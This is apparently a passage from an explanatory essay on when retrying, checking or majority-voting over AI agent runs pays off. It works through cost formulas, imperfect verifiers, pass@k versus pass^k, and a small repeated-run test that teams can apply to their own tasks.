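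### When a second attempt is worth paying for

With most real agents, a failure lowers the chance that the next run succeeds without reducing it to zero. Another attempt is worth its cost if that chance is above (R + C)/V, which is 30 percent in the example. After one failure the chance is p × (1 − between-task share), so a second attempt pays only if

between-task share < 1 − (R + C)/(pV)

In the example, the limit is 0.4. Most of the agents in the repeated-run studies had shares between about 0.45 and 0.8, so a second identical attempt would usually lose money at these prices. If an automatic test makes checks nearly free, the limit rises to 0.8 and a second attempt saves money for nearly all of them.

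A third attempt is harder to justify. For an agent with a 50 percent success rate, a share of 0.7 and success probabilities that follow a beta distribution, the chance of success is 15 percent after one failure and 9 percent after two. If a run costs 10 and a check costs nothing, the user should stop after the second failure.

On a long task, checking the work in stages and redoing only the stage that failed can take less compute than checking at the end and starting over. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where each step used the previous answer. The model got about 5 percent of steps wrong, and without checks it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. When the harness checked every four steps and redid any block that failed, only one chain in 100 ended wrong. This used the equivalent of about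 25 model calls per chain, compared with 16 for an unchecked chain. By the paper's formula, checking only at the end and restarting the whole chain would have used about 38. The check was a small program that computed the right answer independently, and few real tasks have a check like that.

### Checks that miss mistakes

Experts sometimes disagree even when they check carefully. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work such as legal documents and spreadsheets, experts compared an AI's work with a human professional's. They agreed with each other on 71 percent of the comparisons, although each comparison took over an hour on average.

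Zhao and colleagues work out what happens when the user retries until an imperfect check accepts a result. Let e be the chance that an attempt is wrong, a the chance that the check accepts a wrong result, and b the chance that it rejects a right one. Then

share of accepted results that are wrong = ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − b))

If a check accepts one in ten wrong results and every right one, 9 percent of the results it accepts from agent B are wrong.

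The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being wrong, so it doesn't hold for agent A. On the tasks A can't do, every attempt is wrong and each has a 10 percent chance of getting past the check. A user who allows up to five attempts will accept a wrong result on 41 percent of those tasks. Of the results they accept from A, 29 percent will be wrong, compared with 9 percent if they allowed only one attempt per task. So when failures repeat and the check is imperfect, retrying leads users to accept wrong results on tasks they would otherwise have known had failed.

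If the agent makes the identical mistake every time and the check is a fixed program, the check will return the same answer each time, so retrying neither helps nor does further harm. Running a second check on each result reduces the 9 percent to 1 percent if the two checks miss different mistakes, but hardly at all if they miss the same ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate differed sharply from one step of a chain to another, so a formula with a single error rate fit their repeated samples poorly.

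### Failures that cost more than the task is worth

The example so far ruled out using results that might be wrong. Users who do use them risk a loss, L, each time a failure goes unnoticed. One unchecked attempt then nets

pV − R − (1 − p)L

A perfect check costs C and removes the last term, so it is worthwhile if (1 − p)L is greater than C. If a check costs 20 and each unnoticed failure costs 1,000, checking is worthwhile when the agent succeeds less than 98 percent of the time.

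This also applies to tasks the user has selected. In the earlier example of short and long requests, the agent passed 74 percent of the short ones. If an unnoticed failure costs 100, a short request nets 38 unchecked and 44 checked. The unchecked 45 in the table assumes that the user knows exactly which half of the tasks A does well, so a user with only a rough rule should still check.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how serious a mistake must be before an AI tool is no longer worth using. In one experiment, management consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those who used GPT-4 after some training took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, and 60.0 percent of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5 percent. GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per person but added 0.245 wrong answers, so it saved about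 47 minutes for each extra wrong answer. The tool was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes.

An average success rate can also mislead whoever checks the work. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs with nine figures each, and set the true error rate at 30 percent of briefs. Looking up a figure took the reviewer 3 minutes, and letting an error through lost it 600. When Lijo told it the true rate, it looked figures up in all 40 reviews and no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 percent, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3 percent claim as unverified didn't help.

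Lijo tested one AI reviewer, so the result is weak evidence about people. But suppose an agent fails 30 percent of the time on one difficult type of task, which makes up a tenth of its tasks, and never fails on the others. Its average failure rate is 3 percent, and a reviewer who relies on that figure will skip checks on the tasks that need them most.

The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who bears the harm from mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. A slight difference in how well two workers spot errors can therefore lead one to check and the other not to. If a failure hurts the employer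 more than the worker, even a rational worker may check too little. The model is theoretical, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this pressure will grow, because running agents keeps getting cheaper while an expert's time for checking doesn't.

### When a person must do what the agent can't

Leaving a task undone is often impossible, and then the agent's failures add to someone's workload. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimate how much time an expert would save by trying an AI first. On average, the expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes, and reviewers preferred its work to the human expert's 39 percent of the time. If the expert redoes everything else from scratch, the average time per task is

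4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose work reviewers preferred 12.5 percent of the time, the expert would be slower than without it (0.87 times as fast). At these review times, a model has to produce acceptable work on about 28 percent of tasks before trying it saves any time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate the speedup from retrying until a result is good enough. It rises to 1.39 times for GPT-5 and falls to 0.46 times for GPT-4o. They apply each model's average win rate to every task, which treats GPT-5 as a coin-flip agent. If GPT-5 had a 39 percent chance of success on every task, one retry would cut the average time to 333 minutes. If it always succeeded on 39 percent of the tasks and always failed on the rest, one retry would raise the average to 429 minutes, more than the expert needs alone. The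 retry saves time only if GPT-5's between-task share is below about 0.28, and they didn't report that share.

An expert who knew in advance which 39 percent of the tasks GPT-5 could do, and trusted it on those, would need 248 minutes on average and work 1.63 times as fast. For an agent with repeatable failures, knowing where it succeeds would save more time than any number of retries.

Several of these assumptions understate how much the model helps. An expert can adjust the request after a failure, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, and work that loses to a human expert's may still be usable. Lijo estimates that the speed-up from one attempt is between 1.12 times, if every losing result needs a full redo, and 3.56 times, if none needs repair. But the estimates leave out the damage from serious mistakes. Graders judged about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic,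 meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis.

### Voting over several runs

Users can sometimes avoid checking by running the agent several times and taking the most common answer. For a yes-or-no question, three runs give the right majority with probability

p^3 + 3p^2(1 − p)

Taking the majority answer from three independent runs raises an agent's success rate from 70 percent to 78.4 percent. All three runs are right 34.3 percent of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time. At 50 percent, voting changes nothing, and at 30 percent it lowers the success rate to 21.6 percent. If the agent never solves a task, adding more runs to the vote doesn't help.

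The gain from voting depends on the agent's success probability on each task, so the average success rate can't predict it. An agent with p_i = 0.9 on three quarters of its tasks and 0.1 on the rest also averages 70 percent, but a majority vote over three attempts raises its success rate to only 73.6 percent.

Most questions have many possible wrong answers, which makes voting more useful. Zhao and colleagues show that, with enough independent runs, the most common answer is right if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time. Voting over three runs, with ties settled at random, raises its success rate to 47 percent, and more runs raise it further. If the other 60 percent were all the same wrong answer, more runs would lower the success rate. The number of runs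 needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one, so a gap half as large requires about four times as many runs.

The user must also be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a number and difficult for a report or a program. The extra runs cost money too, so with the 70 percent agent and the prices above, three votes beat a single unchecked run only if an unnoticed failure costs more than about 138. At that failure cost, a perfect check priced at 20 would be better than either. Voting is most useful when answers are expensive to check and easy to compare.

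### Which success figure a user should want

Benchmark reports often quote pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, but people who build agents disagree about whether users should care about it. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues against it in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, a January 2026 post. A 20-sided die that must land on one particular face has a pass@100 of 99.4 percent but succeeds on only 5 percent of throws. Someone who gets one good result from an agent in ten tries is annoyed. People also need several steps in a row to go right, which pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, describes better. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) made a similar case about customer support, where an agent that fails every third request isn't ready for use. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries on long tasks take a lot of time and computing.

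A glossary entry on *pass@k* instead calls the metric closer to how people use models in practice. Its example is a model that solves 30 percent of tasks in one attempt and 80 percent in ten, which "clearly knows how to solve the task" but does so unreliably. That is true of many of the tasks but not all, since a model with a 30 percent chance on every task would solve about 97 percent of them in ten attempts, rather than 80.

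Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person in the loop, and software repair can come close to meeting these conditions. If a project already has tests that show whether a bug is gone, the harness can run the agent, run the tests and start again from the original code after a failure. The programmer sees only the version that passed, so the success rate they see is the agent's pass@k. If a run costs 10 and checking is free, an agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each run nets 80 per task this way.

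Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on the price of a run. An agent with a 5 percent chance of success per run needs 20 runs on average. If the task is worth 100, those runs cost 200 in total at 10 each, but 20 in total at 1 each. Retrying also requires tests that cover what the user cares about, and failed attempts must have no lasting effects. A harness can discard a bad change to a program, but it can't take back an email or a refund.

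Anthropic says the choice depends on the product, with pass@k suited to tools where one success is enough and pass^k to agents that must be consistent. That seems right as long as pass@k is reported with the cost of the runs and the error rate of the check. For someone who has to read every result, the success rate of a single run on their own kind of work is more useful.

Even that rate will differ from the benchmark's. In the interview The Transcript Desk published, Barnes points out that users pick tasks they want the model to succeed at. A user who picks well will therefore see agent A succeed far more often than it does on average in the benchmark.

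Users can also choose to delegate the tasks an agent is more likely to fail. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi cite studies in which people relied on AI advice more for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. Those users would see a lower success rate than the benchmark's. When an agent takes whatever arrives in a queue, no one selects its tasks.

### A test that a team can run

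A team can learn roughly which kind of agent it has by running 20 of its own tasks three times each. The tasks should be recent and typical, mixed in about the proportions in which they arrive. Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which is good advice for improving an agent but would make its success rate look too low. Before the first run, the team should write down what counts as a pass, clearly enough that two people who know the work would agree on the result. Each run should start from a clean copy, and spreading the runs over several days helps reveal outages.

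The team then counts the passed runs, the failed runs and the mixed tasks, meaning those with both results. With exactly three runs per task, two simple ratios estimate what it needs to know:

chance that a failed task passes on the next run = mixed tasks / failed runs

chance that a passed task fails on the next run = mixed tasks / passed runs

They work because, over three independent runs, a task with success probability p_i has a 3p_i(1 − p_i) chance of being mixed (at least one success and one failure) and fails 3(1 − p_i) times on average. For agents that succeed half the time, the team should expect the following.

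| Agent | Mixed tasks out of 20 | Chance that a failed task passes next time |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Between-task share of 0.7 | 4 or 5 | 15% |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 10 | 33% |
| Coin-flip | 15 | 50% |

Suppose an agent runs 20 tasks three times each. It passes 8 every time, fails 6 every time and has mixed results on the other 6, for 33 passes and 27 failures in all. After a failed run, the same task has about a 22 percent chance of passing on another run. If a run costs 10, a check costs 20 and a finished task is worth 100, the chance of passing must be above 30 percent to justify a retry, so a retry isn't worthwhile. If a free automatic test replaces the check, the threshold falls to 10 percent and one retry is worthwhile.

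The team should manually examine the 6 tasks that always failed. Anthropic says that when a leading model never passes a task in many runs, the task is usually broken. If the remaining failures share a visible feature, such as a type of file, the team can stop delegating that kind of work. To test this rule, someone should predict the results of about 20 new tasks before running them. If the predictions are no more accurate than ones based only on the agent's average success rate, the failures repeat but nobody can foresee them. The team then has to check every result and give the failed tasks to a person or a different agent.

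Choosing tasks by their past results makes the agent look better than it is. Lijo gives the example of an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task and attempts each one ten times. If a team calls a task reliable after nine or ten passes, 38 percent of the tasks qualify, and their recorded success rate is 93 percent. On fresh runs of those tasks, the agent would still succeed 80 percent of the time. The team can avoid this by using some runs to pick the tasks and others to measure the agent's success rate on them.

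Sixty runs are too few to justify dropping the checks. In the example with a loss of 1,000, the limit is a 2 percent failure rate. Ruling out a higher rate at the 95 percent confidence level takes about 150 checked results without a failure (3 divided by 0.02), and these should come from many different tasks of that kind.

Twenty tasks also give only a rough estimate of how often retries succeed. If 6 of 20 are mixed, the true share could plausibly be from 12 to 54 percent, and the chance that a retry succeeds from about 9 to 40 percent. The test can distinguish an agent like A from one like B, but it isn't precise enough for a close decision. Halving the uncertainty takes about 80 tasks and 240 runs. The team should keep the tasks and run them again after an update.
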